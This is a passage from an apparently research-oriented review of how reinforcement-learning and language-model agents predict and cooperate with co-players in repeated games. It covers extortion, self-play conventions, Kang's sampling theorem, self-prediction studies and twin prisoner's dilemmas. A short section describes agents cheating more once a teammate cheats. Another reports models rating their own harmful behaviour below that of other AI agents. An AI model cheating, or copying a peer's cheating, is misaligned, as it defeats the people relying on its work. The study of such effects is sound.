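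Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, within games through in-context learning and across games through changes to the weights. The extortionate policy in the table above suggests why. If two players both use it, each player's gain over mutual defection has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. But if one player starts to cooperate more, the total payoff rises and that player receives a quarter of the increase, so each has a reason to give in to the other.

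The last stage was less reliable with A2C. In five runs, the two extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

### Co-players outside the mixed pool

The mixed pool has a broad half, made up of random policies, and a narrow half. The random policies include something close to every policy that remembers only one round, but training may still include few games against policies close to a given one. Only one random policy in 100,000 is within 0.1 of tit for tat on all five parameters. PPI's training includes roughly 300,000 games against random policies, so it would contain about three such opponents, with about four more in the initial data. An ideal Bayesian would need little more, because it would lose at most 11.5 nats compared with a learner that knew from the start that its opponent was this close to tit for tat, but a finite network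 has to generalise from other policies.

Policies with longer memories, such as one that defects only after two defections in a row, are missing altogether. The other half of the pool contains only learners that share a design and train at the same time. The pool also has no fictitious players, LOLA agents or independently designed networks. Weis and colleagues report no games against any of these, so their result shows that a diverse pool can lead its own members to cooperate, but not that they would cooperate with outsiders.

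In their second stage, a new agent learned to exploit the frozen one, which shows a risk from outsiders. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, but the A2C extortioner earned about 1.25. The agents that finally cooperate also adapt to their co-players within the game, which is the property the extortioners exploited. A natural test would be to freeze a cooperative agent and train a new one against it, as Piche and colleagues did with their Advantage Alignment model in a negotiation game.

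Weis and colleagues also analyse where PPI training can stop changing. If each agent's model perfectly predicts the games that agent experiences, the agent's policy can be a best response to the model even if the model is wrong about actions the agent never takes. In the proof, the models predict that any untried action leads to the lowest possible reward forever. The Bayesian agents that never left their routine in matching pennies had much the same belief.

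### Self-play and private conventions

Self-play, in which an agent trains only with copies of itself, uses the narrowest pool. The pool changes as the agent improves, but at any moment it contains only one policy. In cooperative games, this can produce conventions that work well between copies but fail with other partners.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2020 with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both score 1 point for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Agents trained through self-play can settle on any of the nine 1-point levers and score 1 every time. But two agents from separate training runs, which each settled arbitrarily on one of the nine, match only one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average.

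Other-Play addresses this by randomly relabelling the nine interchangeable levers for one of the partners during training. The partners can then no longer reliably agree on any of the nine, so they learn to choose the lever with a reward of 0.9, and agents from separate runs do the same. This works only if both partners know which levers are interchangeable and reason about them in the same way. An Other-Play agent would receive no reward when paired with a self-play agent that had settled on one of the nine.

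Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, prevents agents from developing arbitrary codes for their moves. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other limited hints. Agents trained through self-play might come to use a hint about a red card to mean "discard your oldest card". With Off-Belief Learning, an agent interprets past moves as if its partner had followed a fixed base policy, such as acting at random, so a hint conveys only what it literally reveals. But independently trained partners still have to share the base policy.

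Testing an agent against copies of itself, or against new samples from its training pool, therefore cannot show how it will treat agents from outside that pool. In the prisoner's dilemma in Lee and colleagues' tournament, for example, the naive learner scored far lower against DUOS than LOLA did, so testing DUOS against only one of them would have been misleading.

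## What language-model agents assume when they predict each other

A designer can inspect a training pool, but a language-model agent usually enters a game it has never trained on. Its prompt gives the rules, its role and the moves so far, and the model continues the text with a move. If the prompt asks for nothing else, any prediction about the other player stays implicit in that move. Many systems therefore have the model first write a forecast of the other player's next move, then choose its own move with the forecast in its prompt.

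A language-model agent's hypothesis class comes partly from its training data, which includes descriptions and records of people and programs playing many kinds of games. In the ideal case, the model forecasts like a Bayesian whose prior is the mixture of policies in that data, but nobody can list those policies or their weights. The prompt can narrow the class. ShapeLLM's prompts, for instance, contain only the last pair of moves and some running totals, so its agents would struggle to recognise an opponent that reacts to the order of earlier moves.

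Inspecting the model's output probabilities doesn't reveal the class either. A language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, so it never rules out a move. But this is much weaker than absolute continuity. Suppose the opponent always cooperates and the agent always gives cooperation a probability of 99%. The agent then gives 200 cooperative moves in a row a probability of 13%, and 1,000 in a row about 0.004%. It gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero, although the opponent is certain to produce it. The harm is slight here, because each forecast is off by only one percentage point. It is greater when the model never learns the opponent's pattern and its forecasts stay far from the truth.

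### Sampling a hypothesis and responding to it

Kang extends the Kalai and Lehrer theorem to agents that do not maximise their expected payoff. A language model normally samples its words, and Kang cites evidence that its decisions often don't fit the beliefs it reports. Kang's version therefore covers agents that use a form of Thompson sampling, in which they sample one opponent policy from their posterior and play a best response to it.

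Acting on one draw costs something, but Kang shows that the cost has a limit. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected payoff under its own beliefs falls short of the best possible by at most

1 − Σ w(θ)²,

where w(θ) is the posterior weight of policy θ. This is the probability that two independent draws would differ. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, and it shrinks to zero as the posterior settles on one policy. If all players' plans become nearly optimal in this way and their forecasts merge with the truth, play approaches that of an equilibrium, as it does for exact best-responders.

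The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and sampling can change it. With the earlier class of grim trigger and *always defect*, equal weights and δ = 0.9, the best response to this belief is to start by cooperating, so two exact best-responders cooperate forever and collect 30 points each. A sampler cooperates in the first round only if it draws grim trigger, so two samplers both cooperate in a quarter of games. In the rest, at least one defects in the first round and both defect from the second round on. Samplers average 15.75 points each, about half as much. The theorem still holds because mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

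### The conditions of the theorem

Kang needs absolute continuity to show that each agent's forecasts become accurate. For samplers, absolute continuity follows from a stronger condition, that each agent's prior covers a finite set of policies and gives positive weight to the opponent's true policy.

This menu condition is hard to meet because the true opponent is another sampler. In the example above, each player's real policy opens with a coin toss, which neither policy on the menu does. Absolute continuity still holds because each player's belief happens to give the right probability to everything the other might do. It fails with the menu of *tit for tat*, *always cooperate* and *always defect*. A sampler that draws *always cooperate* for its opponent will open by defecting. If the other player cooperated and the sampler next draws *tit for tat*, it cooperates in round two to restore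 cooperation. As with *probe*, no policy on the menu fits those two moves, so an opponent with the same menu gives all three policies zero weight.

The next condition, identifiability, requires that the posterior weight on policies not equivalent to the true one shrink to zero along the path of play. Two policies are equivalent at a given point in the game if every plan the agent could follow from there has the same value against both. The agent's shortfall is then at most twice the weight remaining on non-equivalent policies.

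A failure of identifiability can be harmless. Suppose the candidate policies include both grim trigger and tit for tat. These respond differently to a single defection, but two players who keep cooperating never see that difference, so they never learn which policy they face. This uncertainty does no harm because the best response to either policy is to keep cooperating.

An agent can also satisfy the condition and still score poorly. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, and the agent gives that policy a weight of 0.9 and *always cooperate* a weight of 0.1. Mutual cooperation never changes these weights. If the agent draws a policy from them every round, it has a 10% chance each time of drawing *always cooperate*, in which case it defects to exploit it. The chance that cooperation lasts 20 rounds is only 12%. After the first defection, the agent soon identifies its opponent correctly,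 and both defect forever. The agent averages 21.6 points, while steady cooperation would have scored 30.

Kang also excludes MM* games, such as matching pennies. The result for samplers assumes that the agent carries out the whole plan it has drawn, but the agents in Kang's experiments draw again and re-plan every round.

In a separate result, agents forecast only the next move and best-respond to it. If all players do this deterministically and their forecasts become accurate, play settles into an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

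### Self-play with a supplied menu

Kang tested these predictions by having two fresh copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model, play five repeated games. The first two were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which the players want to make the same choice but prefer different outcomes. In the third, two firms choose between regular prices, promotions and a price war. The fourth pairs a helper with a recipient who may work or shirk. In the fifth, a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer may refuse to buy. Games lasted at least 200 rounds, then continued after each round with probability 0.75. Kang ran each method 20 times per game and scored it on rounds 190 to 200.

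The three methods used the same information differently. In the first, the model chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the other player's move and then chose its own. The third was the sampling method.

On an easy measure, all three methods scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in the buyer-seller game. The measure counted any moves that fitted either an equilibrium of the single-round game or a particular cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual defection and mutual cooperation counted.

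The harder measure counted only moves on the cooperative path. For this test, the prompt described a cooperative strategy for each game and told the agent to strongly expect the other player to follow it. The direct-choice and predict-then-act agents scored 0% in all five games, while the sampling agents scored at least 99.5%. Kang then repeated the test without telling the agents the payoffs, so they had to learn them from noisy rewards.

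| Game | Sampling, payoffs known | Sampling, payoffs unknown | Predict-then-act, payoffs unknown | Direct choice, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Promotions | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Seller and buyer | 100% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

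The gap between the methods is large, but it reflects more than the language model's reasoning. In the sampling method, Qwen only names the opponent's strategy from a list. Ordinary code then simulates each of the agent's own candidate strategies against the named one and plays the most profitable one. In the other two methods, the model chooses the move itself.

The experiments also ensure realizability. The menus that Kang analyses contain the cooperative strategy and seven simple constant or periodic alternatives. They leave out *always cooperate* and any trigger strategy with the same cooperative path and punishments, so every wrong entry eventually predicts a move that doesn't occur. The payoff menu always includes the true table. It offers nine possible values for each combination of moves, or 6,561 payoff tables in a game where each player has two actions.

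Kang checks the menu condition by assuming that the opponent follows the cooperative strategy. The real opponent was a second sampler, whose policy matched that strategy only as long as it kept choosing it from the menu. Both samplers did keep choosing it, which is not surprising because they had the same model, menu, planner and hint about what to expect. The results show that Qwen can recognise a strategy from a short list when the list includes the right answer and the prompt favours it. An opponent whose strategy was missing from the list would be a harder test.

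### Playing well, forecasting well and tracking beliefs

An agent that isn't given a list of hypotheses has to find a suitable one itself. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measures how well language models do this in repeated hide-and-seek. The seeker wins a point by making the same choice as the hider and loses one otherwise, so the game is matching pennies, which Kang's theorem does not cover. The language models play mainly against programs of three levels. Level 0 estimates how often the other player makes each choice, and levels 1 and 2 model the other player as a learner of a lower level. In every round, the researchers can see both the program's belief about the language model's next move and the exact probability of the program's own next move.

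They could therefore score payoffs, forecasts and reported beliefs separately, and the three often diverged. Payoffs were poor at first. A player who tosses a coin breaks even on average. Against the level-2 program, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 13.0 points per 50-round match as seeker and 16.1 as hider, more than the 3-billion-parameter version lost.

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on recorded games, using the best reply to the opponent's actual move as the correct answer. Against the level-2 program, the share of rounds it won rose from 36.5% to 52.3% as seeker and from 35.6% to 48.8% as hider. A second version, also trained to write out the opponent's strategy and next move, improved in both roles too. But in a test on six recorded games, its probability forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, which was better than the original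 model's 0.168 but much worse than the 0.052 from always forecasting one half.

An agent can play well with bad forecasts because, as in the earlier pennies example, its move depends only on whether its forecast is above or below one half. If the opponent will choose the first option with probability 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.16 but leads to the right move, while a forecast of 0.45 has a squared error of only 0.01 but leads to the wrong one.

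A written forecast also does not necessarily explain the move that follows it. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B wrote down a predicted move for the opponent, a best move for itself and a final move. When it played as seeker, its final move matched its stated best move in all 1,000 decisions, but the stated best move was the right reply to its own prediction in only 394. GPT-5.4 was consistent in all 54 decisions of a smaller test. Asking for the written steps raised GPT-5.4's payoff by 9.0 points a match as hider against the level-2 program, but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones.

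To improve the forecasts, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the programs' action probabilities. The prompt gave the opponent's level, parameter settings and starting values, but not its current beliefs or the rule for updating them. On new games, the model's mean squared error was 0.012. The error rose to 0.052 when the prompt included only the history of moves. Without the other details, the model had to work out what kind of opponent it was facing as well as that opponent's current state.

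Some of the increase came from the unfamiliar prompt, because every training example had included the details. The researchers continued the training once with the details always present and once with half the examples lacking them. When the model was then given only the history, its error was 0.049 after the first version and 0.034 after the second. The second version improved forecasts against levels 1 and 2 but worsened them against level 0. The mix of prompts in training affected which opponents the model could recognise, much as a training pool does.

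GPT-5.4 had no special training for the game. When given the complete update rules, it applied them almost perfectly, and 96% of its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability. When it had only the history, its forecast error was 0.064. When it also had to report the opponent's belief, the error was 0.059, a difference that chance could explain. The reported beliefs had an error of 0.027, about twice that of always answering one half. A predictor trained specifically on this task reached a forecast error of 0.019 from the same observations, so the history contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted.

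Xie and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.4's reported beliefs with the correct ones. Over the same 54 decisions, its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and the share of decisions in which it chose the best move rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Beliefs shuffled between decisions did not bring the same gains, so the content of the beliefs mattered. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct hypothesis about its opponent's state than at finding one. However, a correct belief makes this game easy. A hider who expects the seeker to pick the first location will pick the second, so a seeker told of that expectation needs only one step of reasoning.

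The fine-tuned models also played GPT-5.4, which is closer to the case of two language-model agents. The Qwen model that learned from games against six kinds of program won 1.9 points a match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning, won more than 33 points a match in either role against the program that repeats winning moves, but lost 8.6 and 17.5 points a match in the two roles against GPT-5.4. Success against simple programs was a poor guide to how these models would do against another language model.

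### Using oneself as the model of a peer

If the other player runs on the same model, an agent could predict that the other will do what the agent itself would do. This would put the right policy in the hypothesis class without a list of candidate policies, but the agent has to know what it would do. A language model cannot directly inspect its own policy, so it can only answer questions about itself as it would answer any other question.

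Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how accurate such answers are, using nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations from six developers. In one evaluation, they measured for each exam subject how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, then asked the model to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The table gives average correlations over models and evaluations.

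| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
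| Its answer about AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the models' predictions, but asking them about themselves did not. When models could see the test items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves.

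Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, mainly added a bias. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated a rate for themselves that was 0.15 lower than their estimate for AI agents in general when they had only a description of the evaluation, and 0.09 lower when they saw the test items. An agent that used its description of itself to predict a peer would therefore expect too little harmful behaviour.

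A general theory may be enough where assistants behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the predictable variation in how well models answer different exam subjects is specific to one model. In evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, the share is as high as 97%. Knowing that a peer runs on the same model should help most where more of the variation is model-specific, if the agent can use that knowledge.

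An agent could also run the shared model and observe its behaviour instead of asking it for a description. This works if the agent can reproduce the peer's situation exactly, but a peer's instructions and private messages are usually hidden. As the nearest substitute, Blandfort and Pawar generated similar scenarios and measured the model's behaviour in those. The correlation with its behaviour in the real test was only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 in one of the nine evaluations.

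Predicting a peer often means predicting how it will react to a message, and models also misjudge their own reactions. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a given change to a prompt would change their answer. In one case, adding a short piece of misleading information to a simple arithmetic problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

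Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improves such predictions, then tested whether the improvement came from self-knowledge. They trained models to predict how often a change would alter an answer, and compared each model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama did. The comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage for self-prediction, so the evidence is mixed. In most of these comparisons, the predictor's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

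Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, which is a form of co-adaptation. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training changed how the models behaved, so they partly described their earlier behaviour. Zeng and colleagues made smaller adjustments and found no significant benefit from re-measuring the behaviour during training, which suggests that the problem depends on how much the training changes the model.

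### Agents that behave differently in company

Even an accurate record of how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves with other agents. For example, an agent might cheat on 2% of tasks when it works alone, but on 40% once it has seen a teammate cheat.

The agent may not have changed its policy. Testing an agent alone never produces a history in which a teammate has cheated, so a hypothesis that fits all the solo data can still be wrong about the cases that matter in a team.

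A forecaster that relied on the solo record would predict cheating with probability 0.02 even after a teammate had cheated, when the true rate was 0.4. Its extra log loss would be about 0.90 nats per forecast, more than the total loss from forecasting 0.5. It would also misjudge how cheating clusters. If 250 agents each cheated independently with probability 0.02, five would cheat on average, and the chance of more than 20 cheating would be below one in a million. But if cheating spreads between teammates, one early case can lead to many more, so a forecaster needs to know how the agents' choices depend on each other.

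## When the other player runs on the same model

Two agents that run on the same model are likely to make similar choices in similar situations. A learner that treats the other player's choice as unrelated to its own can therefore misjudge what will happen, even if it gives the other player's true policy a positive weight. Adding policies to the hypothesis class doesn't remove this error, because the error lies in how the learner combines its beliefs about the two players.

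### Two correct beliefs that don't fit together

Suppose a model either always cooperates or always defects. An agent running on the model doesn't know which, so it gives each possibility a probability of one half, both for itself and for an opponent running on the same model. Each belief includes the true policy. An agent that keeps the two beliefs separate multiplies their probabilities, while an agent with a joint belief accounts for the policies being the same.

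| Outcome | Separate beliefs | Joint belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only the opponent cooperates | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The separate beliefs together assign half their probability to outcomes that can't occur. In the first round, their log loss on the pair of moves is 1.39 nats, compared with 0.69 for the joint belief.

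Meulemans and colleagues use the term functional similarity for the information that one agent's policy carries about another's. For a hypothesis that pairs the agent's own policy π with an opponent's policy ν, they measure it as

S = ln [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))],

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the pair and the other two terms are the weights of each policy separately. In the example, S is ln 2 for each pair that can occur. The average of S over the prior is the mutual information between the policies, which is zero only if the beliefs about them are independent. Such similarity can come from a shared origin, as when two agents run on one base model, or from separate agents arriving at the same solution to the same task.

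S is also the amount by which a joint belief lowers the ln(1/w) limit on the learner's total loss. This doesn't guarantee a lower loss in every case, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over the hypotheses in the joint prior, the joint belief never predicts worse than the separate beliefs derived from it.

Wrongly believing that the opponent is similar makes an agent's forecasts worse. If the agent is 90% sure that the opponent is a copy and otherwise thinks the policies are independent, it gains 0.64 nats over separate beliefs when the policies match and loses 2.30 when they differ. In this example, one round reveals both policies, and after that joint and separate beliefs give the same forecasts. A joint belief is most useful in situations that neither agent has met before.

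### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which the philosopher David Lewis discussed in 1979, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that treats the copy's choice as unrelated to its own will defect, because defection is dominant. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1 point. An agent that follows this argument through will also correctly predict that its copy defects, and the only open question is what would have happened if it had cooperated.

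Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, holding fixed whatever the action can't influence. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it learns that it took that action. An agent that learns it has cooperated should expect that its copy also cooperated, which gives it 3 points. If it learns it has defected, it should expect only 1 point, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperation.

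For an imperfect copy, the answer depends on what "similar" means. Suppose the co-player matches the agent's action with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. Then

value of cooperating = 3p

value of defecting = 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p,

and evidential reasoning recommends cooperation if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

Suppose instead that both players were going to defect, and the agent considers cooperating. The co-player also switches to cooperating with probability b, and otherwise still defects. Cooperating has an expected value of 3b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/3. This threshold is lower than under the matching rule because a defecting agent now expects 1 point, whereas under the matching rule it has a 1 − p chance of getting 5. A value of 60% for p or b would justify cooperation under the second rule but not the first. An agent that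 reasons causally defects for every value of p and b, because a correlation gives it no influence over the co-player.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns the second rule into an equilibrium concept. In a b-similarity equilibrium, all players use the same strategy, and no player gains by switching to a different one if each of the others makes the same switch with probability b. When b = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b = 1, it is the best outcome the players can reach by all using the same strategy.

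Between these extremes, the starting point matters. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, switching from mutual defection to cooperation raises a player's expected payoff if b is above 1/3. Switching from mutual cooperation to defection gives an expected payoff of 5 − 4b, which is an improvement if b is below 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2, neither mutual defection nor mutual cooperation is stable. If players can also switch to a random mixture of the two actions, the unstable range widens to between 1/4 and 2/3, and in equilibrium each player in that range cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b).

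### The case for each side

A causal reasoner points out that the agent cannot influence the copy's move. A friend who could see that move would advise the agent to defect, whatever it was.

An evidential reasoner replies that exact copies never receive 5 and 0, so this argument compares real outcomes with ones that can't happen. Pairs of evidential reasoners also score three times as much as pairs of causal ones. The causal reasoner can answer that the evidential reasoners are lucky in their opponents, and that each could have had 5 points by defecting. But an agent disposed to defect would have had a copy that defected too. The two reasoners disagree about which of these hypothetical cases should guide a choice, and neither player's past moves can settle that.

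Kundu and colleagues also leave this question open. They offer their equilibrium as a description of how language models behave, and acknowledge that a causal reasoner would reject it as advice.

The dispute matters less to a designer who chooses one policy for both copies. That choice causes both moves, so even a causal reasoner would program the copies to cooperate with each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) studies a related arrangement, in which each player submits a policy that responds to a signal of how different the two submitted policies are. If both policies cooperate only when the difference is small, a player who submits *always defect* instead increases the difference and causes the other policy to defect. Because each player's choice of policy affects the opponent's move through the signal, players can sustain cooperation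 without evidential reasoning, provided that the signal measures the right difference and neither player can fake it.

### Agents that model themselves as part of the world

Meulemans and colleagues build evidential reasoning into a Bayesian learner they call an embedded Bayesian agent. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent's own policy and everything else, including the other players. The agent reweights these hypotheses using its own moves as well as its observations. To evaluate an action, it works out what it would believe after taking it, then predicts the opponent's move from those beliefs.

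In none of the agent's hypotheses does one player's move influence the other's in the same round. The moves are linked only because the agent's own move is evidence about which universe it is in. The calculation requires the agent to give every action a nonzero probability after every history, because otherwise it would have to condition on an event it considers impossible.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using evidential reasoning: it makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it fits language models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but they don't show that a causal reasoner is making a mistake.

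The grain-of-truth problem now extends to the agent's own policy, because its hypotheses must cover the policy it will adopt after reasoning about them. Meulemans and colleagues work through a small example in which the hypotheses do cover it. Two embedded agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same list.

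Here is a version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every main policy on the list defects for some number of rounds and then cooperates forever. Half the weight is on cooperating from the start, a quarter on defecting once first, an eighth on defecting twice, and so on. Tiny weights on other policies keep every move possible, and α is 0.1. Both agents make the same calculations:

| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Both choose |
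|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.65 | 2.80 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.77 | 2.64 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1.96 | 2.38 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.21 | 2.06 | Cooperate |
| 5 | 0.64 | 3.00 | 2.44 | Cooperate |

Each time the agents' moves match, the copy hypothesis becomes more likely. By round 4 it is likely enough to give cooperating the higher value, and both agents cooperate from then on. Each has followed the policy of defecting three times and then cooperating. That policy was on the list with a weight of 1/16, so the prior contains a grain of truth.

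A different list can lead to mutual defection. If *always defect* has half the total weight and the other weights are halved, the probability each agent assigns to facing a copy never rises above about 0.18. Both agents then defect forever, which is also a policy on the list. They would cooperate with this list only if α were above 1/5. As in the earlier class of grim trigger and *always defect*, the prior determines which outcome the agents reach, and either outcome confirms the prior.

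Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity. A description of two identical agents specifies their policy only once, so it is about half as long as a description of two different agents of similar complexity. They also obtain a grain of truth for a much broader class that includes all computable universes, using either reflective oracles or a new kind of predictor that can reason about programs that use it. Finally, they prove that a prior favouring short descriptions always contains some functional similarity on average.

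A match is weak evidence of a copy when many other players would make the same move. If one of the agents in the table instead meets an opponent that always defects, the first three rounds look the same. The agent then cooperates in round 4 and gets 0 points instead of 1. The mismatch rules out an exact copy, so the agent returns to defection. The loss is small here, but it could be much larger if the agent had to make a single high-stakes choice after a long run of uninformative matches.

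### Equilibria with linked beliefs

Nash equilibrium can't describe cooperation between these agents in a single round, because it holds the other player's policy fixed when a player considers deviating. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own joint belief, and that belief gives correct probabilities for the play that actually occurs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one probability distribution over the ways their policies might be related, and use it to predict what would happen if one of them deviated.

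Suppose each twin believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε. A twin that cooperates then expects 3 points, and one that defects expects 1. As ε shrinks to zero, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of both new kinds. If the agents' beliefs about themselves and others are instead independent, a subjective embedded equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

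In repeated games, embedded agents that have a grain of truth and give every action some probability eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If all of them also hold the same joint belief, their play approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. These results extend Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and share its weakness off the path of play.

For example, two unrelated agents could each be certain that the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself. Both would cooperate, so their forecasts would come true and neither would discover that defecting once would have earned it 5 points. Their belief about their relationship is false, yet they satisfy the definition of a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn the rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be part of such an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs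 about actions the agents never take.

A learner that isn't embedded can also cooperate for a mistaken reason. In another of their examples, the learner considers the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. Against a real twin, this hypothesis predicts every round correctly but is wrong about the cause.

### How language models respond to similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They also told it that the other agent had the same information and that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points. Nine models each made ten decisions at every value of X in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

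Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given similarity scores, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten decisions, but always defected at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

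The switch between 60% and 80% doesn't show how the models interpret the score. With these payoffs, the threshold is 50% if the score is the chance that the co-player joins a move to cooperation, and 75% if it is the chance that the co-player makes the same choice rather than the opposite one. In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 or 7 extra points whenever the other cooperated, which lowers the first threshold to 20% or 11% but leaves the second above 50%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully from scores of between 10% and 30%, as the first interpretation predicts. Their written reasoning also usually assumed that a co-player who didn't match their choice would defect.

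The models' reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest. According to a second language model's classification of their arguments, they regularly appealed to the agent's own payoff and rarely to the players' total welfare. As the score rose, the argument that similar agents would reach the same conclusion became more common.

Self-interested cooperation of this kind makes sense only to the extent that the similarity score is sound. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge. The source made little difference, even when it was a comparison of random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also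 cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable.

Real scores gave mixed results. Kundu and colleagues measured how often five of the models gave the same answers on four tests, then let them play each other with those scores. Each player gets 1 point for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The average payoff was 1.71 with scores from a personality test and 1.73 with scores from moral dilemmas, but only 1.02 with scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions on which the models' answers often differed. When the models judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations on that exam, they gave higher scores and the average payoff rose to 1.62. The models were the same in each case, so whether they cooperated depended largely on how similarity was measured.

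These measures miss the similarity that matters most here, which is whether the other model also treats a high score as a reason to cooperate. If Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini agree on 90% of personality questions and both learn this, Gemini will cooperate and GPT 5.4 mini will defect, because only Gemini treats a high score as a reason to cooperate.

### Telling models that they face themselves

Long and Teplica (2025) had already tested a simpler signal, the co-player's name, in *The AI in the Mirror*. Two models played 20 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 of each point they contributed, but the other player also got 0.8. If both contributed everything, each got 16 points, and if neither contributed, each got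 10.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt told each model either that it faced another AI agent or, falsely, that it faced itself. The table shows how much telling the models they faced themselves changed the average contribution per round, over 100 games in each condition. In the second study, the experimenters reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

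| Model | Study 1, both told to value collective welfare | Study 1, both told to be selfish | Study 2, collective | Study 2, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

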